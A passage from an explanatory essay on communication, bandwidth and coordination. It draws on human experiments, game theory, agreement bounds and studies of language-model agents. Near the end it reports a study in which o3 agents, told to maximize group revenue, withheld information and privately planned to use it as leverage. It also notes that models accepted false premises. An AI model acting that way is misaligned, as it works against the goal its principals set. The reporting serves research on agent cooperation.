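In 14 pairs, the director could see the builder's blocks and hands. In another 14, a low barrier hid them from the director, but the pair could still talk. Ten other directors recorded their instructions alone, and ten builders later worked from the recordings.

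| | Building time per model | Models with an error | Blocks in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking, director sees the blocks | 90 seconds | 4% | 0.6% |
| Talking, director can't see the blocks | 194 seconds | 5% | 0.8% |
| Recorded instructions | 245 seconds | 39% | 12.5% |

(A second analysis of the pairs who talked without a view gives 183 seconds instead of 194.)

Hiding the blocks doubled the time pairs took but hardly changed their errors, because they compensated by talking more, using 450 words per model instead of 213. When builders worked from recordings and could not answer the director, errors were about eight times as common. Yet the recordings gave directors ample one-way bandwidth. Directors could study the model for as long as they liked before speaking, and took 274 seconds per model on average. Builders could pause and rewind, and did so nearly eight times per model.

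The builder who used the worst recording got all ten models wrong. When Clark and Krych gave the same recording to a second builder, he got nine wrong. This suggests that the instructions were at fault, and the director had no way to find that out. The best pair with a recording did only as well as the worst pair who could talk.

The videotapes show why a view of the blocks saved so much time. Builders often held a block over the place where they thought it should go, and the director said "yes" or corrected them. One director rejected three positions and accepted a fourth within four seconds. On average, builders started these movements about half a second before the director finished describing the place, and directors often broke off their own sentences to respond. For one model that Clark and Krych timed in detail, pairs with a view spent 5% of their time checking that blocks were in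 the right place, compared with 21% for pairs without a view.

In half the trials, a high barrier also kept the partners from seeing each other's faces. Faces convey a lot of information, but very little of it is about where a block should go. Pairs were eight seconds faster when they could see faces, but that difference could easily be due to chance, and seeing faces made no measurable difference to anything else.

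A video link may not help as much as being in the room, even if it shows the work. *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* (Gergle, 2004) describes a study in which experts helped people repair a bicycle. Pairs were substantially faster side by side than over an audio link, but adding video from a camera on the worker's head made them no faster overall, possibly because the expert could see only what the worker was facing and couldn't point at anything.

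For Ruth and Dan, these results suggest that a shared view of the file and quick replies would help more than longer messages or a video call that shows only their faces. The *CollabSim* results for the AI guide that could see its partner's drawing also support this.

### Giving AI models more turns

If replies are so useful to people, AI models might also do better with more of them. *MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having pairs of models converse over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns, with total bandwidth fixed at 128 tokens per model. With two turns, one model can send a single message of up to 128 tokens before the other acts. With 16, each model can send eight messages of up to 16 tokens.

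More turns should never hurt, because a player with eight short messages can split one long message into eight pieces while its partner adds nothing. The pair can also use the turns to ask questions, which should help when the sender doesn't know what the partner needs, as in the manual problem.

The five tasks all require the players to combine private information:

- In chess, each player sees a board from the same game, and they have to work out which position came first.
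- In a picture question, each player sees one of two images, and they answer a question about both.
- In two matching tasks, one player describes an image and the other has to find it among six photographs or four geometric shapes, or say that it isn't there.
- In the name game, each player has a list of people and their details, and they have to find the one person on both lists.

Eisenstein and colleagues ran 1,000 examples of each task on five models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Accuracy mostly stayed flat or fell as the number of turns grew, and in the matching tasks it fell for every model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason privately before each message, its accuracy on the picture questions fell from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with 16.

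Without that private reasoning, the same model improved from 53.2% to 59.3%. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reasoning and dialogue may sometimes play similar roles. If so, the extra turns may have helped by giving the model more steps to think, rather than more information from its partner.

The name game was the only task where accuracy rose substantially with more turns, but this is weak evidence of better understanding because more turns gave the players more guesses. They mostly suggested one person per turn until they found a match or ran out of turns. A simple program that suggested people at random improved in much the same way, and with 16 turns it beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning.

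The researchers also tested the claim about bandwidth more directly by keeping the length of each turn the same and allowing more turns, which increased the total number of tokens. The extra turns did not consistently improve the performance of Gemini 2.5 Flash or the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash on the matching tasks or the picture questions. They did help Gemini 3.5 Flash in chess, probably because the players could describe their boards more fully.

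In chess, the players can compare piece counts instead of describing their whole boards. Captured pieces never return, so the player with more pieces nearly always has the earlier position. A count between 2 and 32 takes five bits. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tried counting, and it sometimes miscounted. Other models tended to list what looked like random parts of their boards.

In the matching tasks, the models used their turns poorly mainly because they stopped too soon. Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 turns on average with the photographs, although the instructions encouraged it to ask when unsure. Since each turn was short, stopping early also meant that the pair exchanged fewer tokens and left available bandwidth unused.

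Eisenstein and colleagues looked for other causes in the wording. One possible cause was that the models agreed with each other too readily. They apologized needlessly and sometimes accepted false premises, but they judged proposed answers fairly well. When one Gemini 2.5 Pro player in chess suggested an answer early and the other accepted it, the answer was right 95% of the time, compared with 91.4% for all its games with the same number of turns. The models also used little filler. On a measure of how much content the words carry, their messages about the photographs scored between 40 and 70, while people's scored about 25.

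People stayed on the same subject from one turn to the next more than nearly all the models did. This difference may be part of the explanation, but private reasoning made the models' conversations less coherent even where it improved their results.

In an earlier study with the same photographs, people found the right one 86 to 91% of the time, using about 60 words between them. They did better than any of the models and, by the researchers' count, used fewer tokens. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed. People had to rule out 12 wrong photographs instead of six, but they knew that one always matched. They also spoke aloud, had no limit on words or turns, and were trying to finish as many examples as possible in five minutes. Still, their turns were only about ten words long, and many included an "okay" or an "um".

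The main tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and Eisenstein and colleagues found similar trends in newer versions of Gemini Flash. Models that are better at deciding what to ask and when to stop could gain more from the same number of turns.

### Why confirmations can fail

Ruth's reply can show Dan that she has understood him, but she may wonder whether he received it. Her doubt matters if messages can go missing and each of them should act only when the other does too.

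Computer scientists have studied an extreme case, the coordinated attack problem, since the 1970s. Two generals are on opposite sides of an enemy. They win if both attack at dawn, but if only one attacks, that general's army is destroyed. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes an attack and waits for a confirmation. The second sends one but won't attack without knowing it arrived.

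Suppose some exchange of messages made it completely safe for both generals to attack, and take the shortest such exchange. The general who sends the last message can't tell whether it arrives, so that general has to attack either way. The other general must then attack even without receiving it, since otherwise the sender might attack alone. The exchange would therefore work without its last message, which contradicts the assumption that it was the shortest. So generals who won't attack without communicating can never make an attack completely safe.

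The two generals lack common knowledge of the plan. After the first message arrives, the second general knows the plan. After a confirmation arrives, the first general knows that the second knows it. Each further message that arrives adds one more layer of knowledge, but common knowledge requires infinitely many layers. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved that no exchange over a channel that may lose messages can create common knowledge of such a plan.

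In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a game in which even ten confirmations aren't enough. Here is a version with Ruth and Dan.

Their program usually runs on a customer's old server, in which case both should use an old file format. There is a 20% chance that the customer has upgraded, in which case both should use a new format. Only Ruth finds out whether the customer has upgraded. If both choose the right format, each gets 10 points. If both choose the wrong one, neither gets anything. If only one of them uses the new format, that person loses 15 points and the other gets nothing.

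When there is an upgrade, Ruth's computer automatically emails Dan's. His computer confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until an email fails to arrive. Each email has a 1% chance of failing, so the computers send 100 emails on average before they stop. Each programmer can see how many emails their own computer has sent. Suppose Ruth sensibly uses the old format when there is no upgrade.

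1. If Dan gets no email, he is more than 99% sure that there was no upgrade, so he uses the old format.
2. If Ruth's computer has sent one email and received no confirmation, either her email failed or Dan's reply did. Her email failing is slightly more likely, because his computer could reply only if hers arrived. If it failed, Dan is using the old format.
3. If Dan's computer has sent one confirmation and received nothing more, either his confirmation failed or Ruth's next email did. If his failed, Ruth is in the position described in step 2.

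Ruth's problem in step 2 comes down to one probability. If each email fails with probability ε, the chance that hers failed, given that she has heard nothing back, is

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1 / (2 − ε),

which is about 50.3% here. If she switches to the new format, she gets at best 0.497 × 10 − 0.503 × 15, or about −2.6 points. She gets at least zero by staying with the old one, so she stays. Dan can work this out, so in step 3 he faces the same odds and stays too. The reasoning continues for any number of emails, so even after 100 confirmations both use the old format.

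A better channel doesn't solve this. If the computers used extra bandwidth to send every email three times, the chance of losing all three copies might fall to one in a million. But 1/(2 − ε) is always more than a half, so the argument still holds.

Rubinstein himself found it hard to imagine that someone who saw 17 messages on their screen would refuse to switch. The argument requires each player to reason through every layer and expect the other to do the same. It also depends on details of the game that Ruth and Dan could often change.

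They could stop sending confirmations. Suppose Ruth's computer sends a single email and both know that Dan's won't reply. If there is an upgrade, Dan receives the email 99% of the time, so switching gives Ruth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 15 = 9.75 points on average. If Dan receives it, he knows that she is switching. So both use the new format in 99% of upgrades, whereas they never used it when confirmations were unlimited. Ruth no longer worries when she hears nothing, because she didn't expect a reply. A fixed number of confirmations can work for the same reason. Extra bandwidth does help here if it is used to repeat the email, because Dan is then more likely to receive it.

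Near-certainty is also enough when the loss from acting alone is small. If the lone switcher lost 5 points instead of 15, Ruth would gain about 2.5 on average by switching, even if she had received no confirmation. In general, she gains on average by switching if the loss is less than (1 − ε) times the gain from success.

The game also penalizes only the player who switches alone. If both players lost 15 points for a mismatch, Ruth would lose as much by staying behind as by switching alone. They could then agree to switch whenever the first email arrives, and neither would want to break the agreement. Most teamwork is closer to this version of the game, so an occasional lost message usually causes an occasional mistake rather than a complete failure to coordinate.

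A shared view can avoid the problem because it doesn't build common ground one message at a time. Clark and Krych argue that when a Lego builder held a block in front of the director, both could take its position as common ground at once. Ruth and Dan can do the same with a line of code on a screen, as long as each can tell that the other is looking at it.

### How few messages bring two people to agree

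Common knowledge is hard to reach, but it can rule out disagreement. In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two honest, rational people have the same prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if each person has different evidence.

Suppose Ruth and Dan both think the merged program has a 50% chance of working. Each then runs a separate test. Ruth's result is three times as likely if the program works as if it doesn't, so she raises her estimate to 75%. Dan's result is four times as likely if the program doesn't work as if it does, so he lowers his to 20%.

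Ruth tells him "75%". Since he knows where she started, he can work out that her evidence favors success by 3 to 1. He combines this with his own evidence and gets odds of 3 to 4 for success, or about 43%, and tells her that number. She can then work out what his test must have shown and moves to 43% as well, without either of them having to describe their tests.

People with more complicated evidence may need many rounds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once thought they might need to exchange almost everything they knew. Aaronson, in *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, explains that he had conjectured this as a reason why even honest people who trust each other might disagree. He then proved it wrong. For two people with the same prior to come within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, they need to exchange only on the order of

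1 / (δε²) bits.

Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two people who start with the same prior can bring their probability estimates within 10 percentage points of each other 90% of the time by exchanging at most 1,000 bits, times some constant. Coming within one point equally often takes at most 100 times as many. These limits don't depend on how much the two people know.

The reason is roughly that messages can't keep changing people's estimates by a significant amount indefinitely. While the two still disagree by more than ε, their messages move their estimates by about ε at a time, and a rational person can't predict whether the next move will be up or down. A probability moving randomly in steps of that size takes on the order of 1/ε² steps to cover the distance between 0 and 1, or about 100 steps if ε is 0.1.

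So honest people with the same prior don't need much bandwidth to agree. But they can agree without sharing all their useful information. In the earlier connector example, both agents gave a 50% chance of a match, so they agreed from the start, even though their combined information was enough to determine the answer. Aaronson's result limits how much communication people need for their opinions to match, but acting well may require more than matching opinions.

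### Starting from different priors

Sharing a prior matters because it lets Dan work out from Ruth's number how strong her evidence was. Suppose that, before any tests, she gave the program a 90% chance of working and he gave it 50%. After her test she says "96%". If Dan assumes that she also started at 50%, he will think her test favored success by 27 to 1, when it was only 3 to 1. Combining this with his own result takes him to 87%. If Ruth makes the same mistake about him, she also ends at 87%, but they agree only because Dan has counted her initial optimism as evidence.

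If they describe their tests in full instead, his estimate goes to 43% and hers goes to 87%. They now have the same evidence but still disagree by 44 points, and sending the test results again in more detail won't change that.

An AI model and a person are unlikely to share a prior, since they have learned about the world in very different ways. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026, first posted in 2025) therefore asks how much communication agents need to reach agreement without one. N agents, some human and some AI, have to agree on M objectives, such as how helpful or how harmful an action would be. Each objective depends on which of D possible states the world is in. As before, the agents' estimates have to come within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

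Nayebi shows that rational agents can always manage this with a number of messages on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first part is the communication needed to reach a shared prior. The agents tell each other their estimates, and a surprising message lets at least one of them rule something out. They continue until their beliefs fit a single prior, which they all adopt. With N agents and D states, each agent can rule things out fewer than D times, and up to about N messages may pass before anyone learns something new. That gives N²D messages for each objective. The second part is the communication needed to agree once they have a shared prior, much as in Aaronson's result.

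For two agents and one objective, the formula simplifies to D + 1/(ε²δ²), ignoring constants. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000. If the objective depends on 30 yes-or-no facts about the world, there are 2³⁰ possible states, so D is about a billion. Agents with a shared prior would not need to exchange those billion messages.

This is the number of messages that is always enough, and the agents may often need far fewer. Nayebi also proves lower limits. In the worst case, any method at all needs on the order of

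MN² log(1/ε) bits.

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this lower limit, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it, but the limit doesn't include D. Nayebi proves a lower limit that includes D only for a narrower class of methods, in which each bit changes the agents' beliefs by a limited factor and the agents first build a shared prior in a particular way. In the worst case, these methods need on the order of MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures how far apart the priors are. Nobody has shown that every possible method needs that many bits.

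When the amount agents must communicate grows in proportion to the number of possible states, more bandwidth helps little. Each additional yes-or-no fact that matters doubles the number of states, so doubling the bandwidth lets the agents handle only one more fact in the same time. A millionfold increase, the upper end of what Musk hopes for, would let them handle about 20 more.

These agents are also better reasoners than any person or AI model. They have unlimited time to think, report their estimates honestly, and have common knowledge of what each could have observed. Nayebi also studies agents with limited computing power, who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling them. If their priors differ mainly over something extremely rare, the number of samples they need can grow exponentially with D, whatever the speed of the channel. In one example, two such agents start with the same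 prior and accept very loose agreement, but have to look like perfect reasoners to an outside observer. The limit Nayebi proves for them is far larger than the number of atoms in the universe, so this method would be impractical, though a different one might not be.

Nayebi concludes that people should ask AI systems to agree with them on a small set of objectives, and focus on the situations where a mistake would be dangerous. Ruth and Dan can similarly limit what they agree on. To fit their edits together, they need to agree on which code runs first and what it passes to the other, and they can check that by running the program. They don't have to agree on how likely merged programs are to work in general, or on which of them writes better code.

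## When the speaker's interests differ from the listener's

So far, Ruth and Dan have wanted the same thing. Now suppose they share a fixed amount of testing time, and Ruth decides how much of it goes to Dan's compression code. Only Dan knows what share his code needs. Ruth wants to give it exactly that share, but Dan wants slightly more, to be safe. He can write to her as much as he wants, but his messages are cheap talk, which means he gives up nothing by sending them, and they don't bind anyone and can't prove anything.

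Suppose Dan reports a number to Ruth and wants her to think it is slightly higher than it is. If she believed whatever he reported, he would add a little to the true number. She would start subtracting that amount, so he would add more, and she would soon learn nothing from exact numbers. Extra bandwidth wouldn't help, because he could exaggerate just as easily in a longer message.

### How much a biased speaker can reveal

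Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a speaker like Dan can still convey. In the simplest version of their model, the share his code needs is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Ruth chooses the share a that she gives him. Her loss is (a − θ)² and his is (a − θ − b)², so she wants to choose θ and he wants her to choose θ + b. Both of them know b, which is his bias. Dan doesn't want more than θ + b, because Ruth's backups also need testing.

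Crawford and Sobel looked for equilibria, in which neither person could do better by changing only their own strategy. They found that Dan reveals only which of a few intervals θ lies in, as if he could say only "low", "medium" or "high". Ruth can believe such a vague message because Dan can exaggerate only by moving up a whole interval, which would usually bring him much more time than he wants.

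The borders between the intervals follow from his bias. Ruth responds to each message by choosing the middle of its interval. If θ lies exactly on a border, Dan must like the responses on either side equally, since otherwise he would switch messages for some values near it. So the action he wants there, θ + b, has to be halfway between the two middles. This makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length x, then N intervals cover the whole range when

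Nx + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since x has to be more than zero, the most intervals possible is the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

Suppose b = 0.05, so Dan wants five percentage points more than his code needs. The number of intervals N he can use is limited because 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1. It is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so he can use at most three. Their lengths are about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, which puts the borders near 0.133 and 0.467. Ruth gives him the midpoint of the interval he reports, which is about 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. If θ is at the upper border, 0.467, Dan wants 0.517, which is halfway between the upper two amounts, so he is indifferent between reporting those two intervals.

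A choice among three messages can convey at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58. The average is about 1.40 bits because the intervals aren't equally likely. A two-bit channel is therefore enough, and a wider one would convey no more.

| Dan's bias b | Most intervals | Most bits | Ruth's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.0833 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.0308 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1.58 | 0.0159 |
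| 0.01 | 7 | 2.81 | 0.0033 |
| 0.001 | 22 | 4.46 | 0.0003 |

Once Dan's bias b reaches 0.25, Ruth learns nothing from his message and gives him half the time whatever he writes. Below 0.25, his bias has to fall to about a quarter of its size for the number of intervals to double, so each extra bit requires a much closer match between their interests.

Dan doesn't gain from any of this. Ruth allows for his bias, so on average she gives him exactly what his code needs. With b = 0.05, his average loss is 0.0184. If he could commit to telling her the exact truth, his loss would be 0.0025 and Ruth would be better off too, but he can't commit in cheap talk.

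The table shows the best case. There is always another equilibrium in which the pair communicate nothing, even if their interests are identical (Sobel, 2007, *Signaling Games*). If Ruth ignores everything Dan writes, he has no reason to write anything informative, and if he writes nonsense, she is right to ignore it. But when Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang had people play a version of this game in a 2006 study, speakers revealed more of the truth, and listeners trusted them more, than the equilibrium predicts. The limit is therefore a better guide to what calculating speakers will reveal than to what colleagues with ordinary scruples will.

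### Longer conversations and noisy ones

The limit also applies only to a single message. Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, showed that long conversations can achieve more, even when only one side has private information. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, found that a face-to-face meeting followed by a written report is enough. In almost all cases, this allows an equilibrium that both people would prefer beforehand to any equilibrium with a single message. It can work even when Dan's bias is so large that a single message would convey nothing.

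Here is how it can work if b = 0.1. With one message, Dan can reveal only whether θ is above or below 0.3.

1. At the meeting, Dan says whether θ is above or below 0.2. At the same moment, he and Ruth each name a number from 1 to 9 at random.
2. They add the two numbers and divide by 9. The meeting succeeds if the remainder is between 0 and 4, which happens five times in nine. Neither of them can change those odds as long as the other chooses at random.
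3. If Dan said "above" and the meeting succeeded, he then reports whether θ is above or below 0.4. Otherwise he reveals nothing more.

Suppose θ is just under 0.2, so Dan wants about 0.3. If he admits that θ is below 0.2, Ruth gives him 0.1. If he says "above", she gives him 0.3 with a five in nine chance, and otherwise 0.6, which is far too much. That risk is just large enough to stop him from exaggerating. The random numbers contain no information about θ, so the conversation works because of its structure rather than its bandwidth.

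Making the channel less reliable can help too. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives an example with the same bias, in which the channel replaces one message in 126 with a random number. Dan sends one agreed number if θ is between 0.04 and 0.32, another if it is higher, and a random number if it is lower. When Ruth receives a random number, there is a five in six chance that θ is below 0.04 and a one in six chance that the channel garbled his message, so she gives him 0.1 instead of the 0.02 she would give if she were sure that θ was below 0.04. Dan is willing to admit that θ is very low because doing so now gets him more time, and his messages can distinguish three intervals instead of two.

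Blume and colleagues show that a small amount of noise improves the best result at almost every bias below 0.5. They also describe Roger Myerson's earlier example, in which two people can communicate by a carrier pigeon that arrives half the time, but not by a reliable messenger. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two situations. If it doesn't arrive, the recipient can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent, and that uncertainty makes the sender willing to use it.

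In the two examples, these gains are small. Ruth's average squared error falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300 with either the meeting or the noise, and even an impartial mediator who passed messages between them couldn't reduce it further. If Dan's bias were halved, one ordinary message would cut the error to 0.0159. The gain is larger where a single message conveys nothing. At b = 0.25, the right amount of noise cuts the error from 0.083 to about 0.063. But both people have to know the bias exactly and follow an elaborate strategy, which few colleagues would do.

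### Claims the listener can check

A wider channel may help more if it lets Dan prove what he says. Suppose he wants as much testing time as possible. Cheap talk then conveys nothing, because he would always send whichever message got him the most time. But if he can attach test logs that he can't fake, he will do so whenever they show that his code needs a lot of time. If he sends no logs, Ruth will suspect that his code needs little, so he will also send logs that show a moderate need. Sobel explains that this reasoning continues until only someone with the lowest possible need has nothing to gain from proving it. Dan therefore reveals how much time his code needs, although his interests haven't changed.

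Whether more bandwidth helps here depends on what the speaker can prove. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can show that she plays at least as well as she just did, but can't show that she doesn't play better. If Dan wanted less testing time and sent Ruth his logs, she might wonder whether he had left out the ones from his worst failures.

Ruth may also learn something from unproven claims if they cover more than one subject. Sobel describes research in which a speaker can credibly rank several quantities but cannot credibly say how large any of them is. If Dan handles both compression and printing, he may be able to tell her truthfully which needs more testing, because exaggerating the need of one would take testing time from the other.

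Ruth could also ask someone else. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. They found that consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. So Ruth would learn more from someone who wants Dan to have less time than from another programmer who wants him to have more.

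### True information that leaves everyone worse off

In 1971, the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that even true, free and public information can leave everyone worse off.

Suppose Ruth and Dan each own a house worth $400,000, on opposite banks of a river. A flood will destroy one of the houses, and each is equally likely to be the one. They plan to sign an agreement to split the loss, which would leave each of them with $200,000 for certain. Both prefer that to an even chance of $400,000 or nothing.

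Suppose a flood will destroy either Ruth's house or Dan's, with equal probability, and they plan to sign an agreement to share the loss. If a forecaster announces which house the flood will hit before they sign, the owner of the other house no longer has a reason to sign. Knowing that the announcement would leave each of them with an even chance of losing everything, both would have voted beforehand to keep the forecast secret. Ruth can't protect herself by ignoring the forecast, because Dan would still act on it.

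The forecast does harm because it arrives before they have signed and they can't use it for anything else. It would do no harm if they signed first, and it might be very valuable if they could use it to build a flood wall. A team with a shared goal wouldn't have this problem, because its members would split the loss whatever they learned.

### Announcing what one will do

Dan's messages so far have been about facts. He could also tell Ruth what he plans to do. As with facts, whether she should believe him depends on what he would gain by lying.

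In a two-player hunt, Dan and Ruth each choose whether to hunt a stag or hares. If both hunt the stag, each gets 9 points. If only one does, that player gets nothing and the other gets 8. If both hunt hares, each gets 7. Dan does better when Ruth hunts the stag, whatever he does himself, so he would say "stag" even if he planned to hunt hares. Sobel reports that Robert Aumann used a simple game in which one outcome is best for both players to argue that no message sent beforehand would be credible if sending it didn't itself affect the payoffs.

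In the four-player hunt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, a hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do. A model that plans to hunt hares therefore gains nothing by saying "stag", which makes the message easier to believe. In groups of four different models, "stag" made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Words such as "together" worked less well, apparently because they didn't name an action.

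The 48.3% cooperation rate that Yao and colleagues cited for these groups is probably too low. Another version of the paper gives 96.7%, twice as high. The version with the lower figure also reports that groups made up of two pairs of related models cooperated 50% of the time when they could send messages. But it says that every player in those groups earned 30 points over three rounds, which is possible only if all four hunted the stag every time. The lower figures therefore seem to be half of what they should be. If so, a single word was enough to get almost full cooperation, and a wider channel could have improved it very little.

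### Promises and trust

In a social dilemma, each person does better by not cooperating, but everyone does better if all cooperate, so knowing what others intend is not enough to secure cooperation. The same researchers also had their models play such a game. Each of four players receives 20 tokens per round and can put some into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token contributed brings the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the contributor. Even a player who is certain that everyone else will contribute earns more by keeping her tokens.

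Communication still helps people a lot in such games. Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis found that it raised cooperation by about one standard deviation on average. Face-to-face discussion raised it by 1.21 standard deviations and written messages by 0.46. Both figures compare communication with no communication, and the experiments also differed in other ways, so the gap between the figures is only indirect evidence about the effect of adding bandwidth to an existing channel.

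In 2002, Nathan Bos and colleagues had groups play a social dilemma game while communicating face to face, by video, by audio or by text chat. All three richer channels led to significantly more cooperation than text. Groups using video or audio cooperated nearly as much as groups in the same room, but they took longer to reach full cooperation, and their cooperation broke down more easily when someone behaved selfishly.

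The large improvement came when players could hear each other's voices. Video carries much more information than audio but was not far better, so bandwidth was probably not the main reason. Text already let players state their intent, since a promise to contribute takes only a few typed words. Hearing a voice may make a promise easier to believe or harder to break.

Other experiments suggest that promises matter. Robyn Dawes and colleagues found in 1977 that discussing the dilemma raised cooperation, while discussing an unrelated subject did little. In 1994, Norbert Kerr and Cynthia Kaufman-Gilliland tested whether discussion works by making people care more about their group or by leading them to make promises and keep them. Discussion raised cooperation by about the same amount however much cooperating helped the group. This fits promise-keeping better, because if people mainly cared about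 the group, discussion should have had less effect when cooperating did the group little good.

Talking can also give players more reasons to be angry with each other. In one version of the models' game, players could punish someone by spending one token to take three from them. Talking raised contributions from 48% of players' tokens to 71% but lowered their average earnings from 184.4 tokens to 127.5, so measuring only contributions would have made the channel look helpful. Since every contribution increased the group's total, the losses must have come from punishment.

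In another version, the game multiplied the pot by 4. Three OpenAI models contributed nothing when they couldn't talk and everything when they could, and their earnings rose from 192.1 tokens to 480. But with four players sharing the pot, each player got back exactly one token for every token they contributed. They lost nothing by contributing, so they only needed to agree to do it, and the result is weak evidence about whether talk can overcome a real conflict of interest.

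### When responses arrive late

Latency can change what agents have to gain from cooperating, even if bandwidth stays the same. Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, had pairs of language models play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, with each model choosing every second whether to cooperate. Each earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if neither did. A model that defected while the other cooperated earned 5. The researchers added a delay before each choice took effect and the other model could see it.

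Cooperation fell when the delay was 5 or 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 or 20. With a moderate delay, a model could defect for several seconds before its partner responded. One model took the lack of a response as a sign of patience and defected again. Nishimoto and colleagues suggest that longer delays made one defection less likely to set off a rapid series of others. A simple program reproduced the pattern. It usually copied the other player's last visible move, and when it didn't, it was more likely to defect the longer the delay was.

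The models couldn't talk, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when promises arrive late. The researchers ran only ten games at each delay and gave every model the same agreeable but careless and anxious personality. The drop at moderate delays makes sense for other agents too, since nobody can respond to a broken agreement before finding out about it. The recovery at longer delays may depend more on how forgiving these models were.

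### When helping costs nothing

Agents may fail to share information even when they have no reason to withhold it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested this with groups of ten agents, all running on the same model. Each group had 100 pieces of information between them, and a public list showed who had what. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. Agents could request and send as many pieces as they liked without penalty, and the sender kept a copy.

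The researchers told every agent to maximize the group's total revenue. The agent that submitted a completed task earned $10,000, and those that had helped earned nothing. A selfish agent would therefore have no reason either to share or to refuse, while one that followed its instructions would always share. A simple program that always shared completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds, and the researchers used that total as the joint optimum.

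OpenAI's o3 reached only 16.9% of that, compared with 50.4% for the smaller o3-mini and 78.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A lack of messages didn't cause the shortage of completed tasks. Agents running on o3 exchanged 29 messages per completed task, while those running on Gemini 2.5 Pro exchanged about three.

A low score could mean that agents refused to help or that they didn't know what to ask for. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, a program requested every missing piece from everyone who had it, so the models only had to send what others needed. In the other, a program answered every request truthfully, so the models only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their finished tasks. The table gives the results as percentages of the optimum. The last two columns, calculated from the reported gains, show the results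 after the researchers gave the models more explicit instructions or paid them to share.

| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic replies | Explicit instructions | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 77 | 67 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 10 | 7 |
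| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 37 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 69 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 81 | 80 |

With automatic replies, o3 did nearly as well as possible, so it could request information and use it. With automatic requests, it did no better than before, which suggests that it was withholding what others needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, usually sent what others requested but was bad at making requests.

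The private reasoning that the agents wrote before acting also suggests that o3 withheld information deliberately. In 39.3% of its notes, o3 explicitly planned to withhold something or use it as leverage, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. One o3 agent called some information "a great bargaining chip", although nobody in the game had anything to gain by bargaining. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that such notes may justify a choice rather than cause it.

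The results for o3-mini are harder to explain. It answered 94.6% of requests in the normal game, but its score fell from 50.4% to 17.2% when a program made the requests automatically. The score shouldn't have dropped so far if that condition measured only willingness to help. The program asked every holder for every missing piece, so the models may have struggled with the number of requests or treated them differently from a colleague's. Some of the apparent withholding may therefore be difficulty handling so many requests.

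The explicit instructions told agents to request everything they needed, send whatever others asked for, and submit tasks as soon as they could. Under the bonus, agents earned $1,000 for each piece of information they shared. The researchers expected instructions to help models that lacked competence and the bonus to help those that withheld information. That fits o3, whose score nearly tripled with the bonus, though only to about half of what was possible. But GPT-5-mini, which also seemed to be withholding information, gained more from the instructions than from the bonus, and GPT-4.1-mini, which was bad at asking, reached only about 10% even with the instructions.

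Yadav and colleagues also tried giving the agents less information by hiding public announcements, the other agents' earnings, and each agent's own earlier private notes. Seven of the eight models did better, though two only slightly. GPT-4.1-mini's score more than doubled, to about 12%, and GPT-5-mini's rose by almost half. Claude Sonnet 4 did 15% worse, perhaps because it had been using the other agents' progress to decide what to do next.

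## Whether understanding a partner leads to acting well together

Even if Ruth knows exactly what Dan wants and how he plans to do it, their merged program may still fail. To test step 3, researchers have to improve what agents know about each other and then see whether they act better together. Yao and colleagues did this with the resource-sharing game from the first section, where opening a channel raised pairs' performance from 18.0% to 63.2% of the joint optimum when their goals conflicted most.

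### A game with a known best answer

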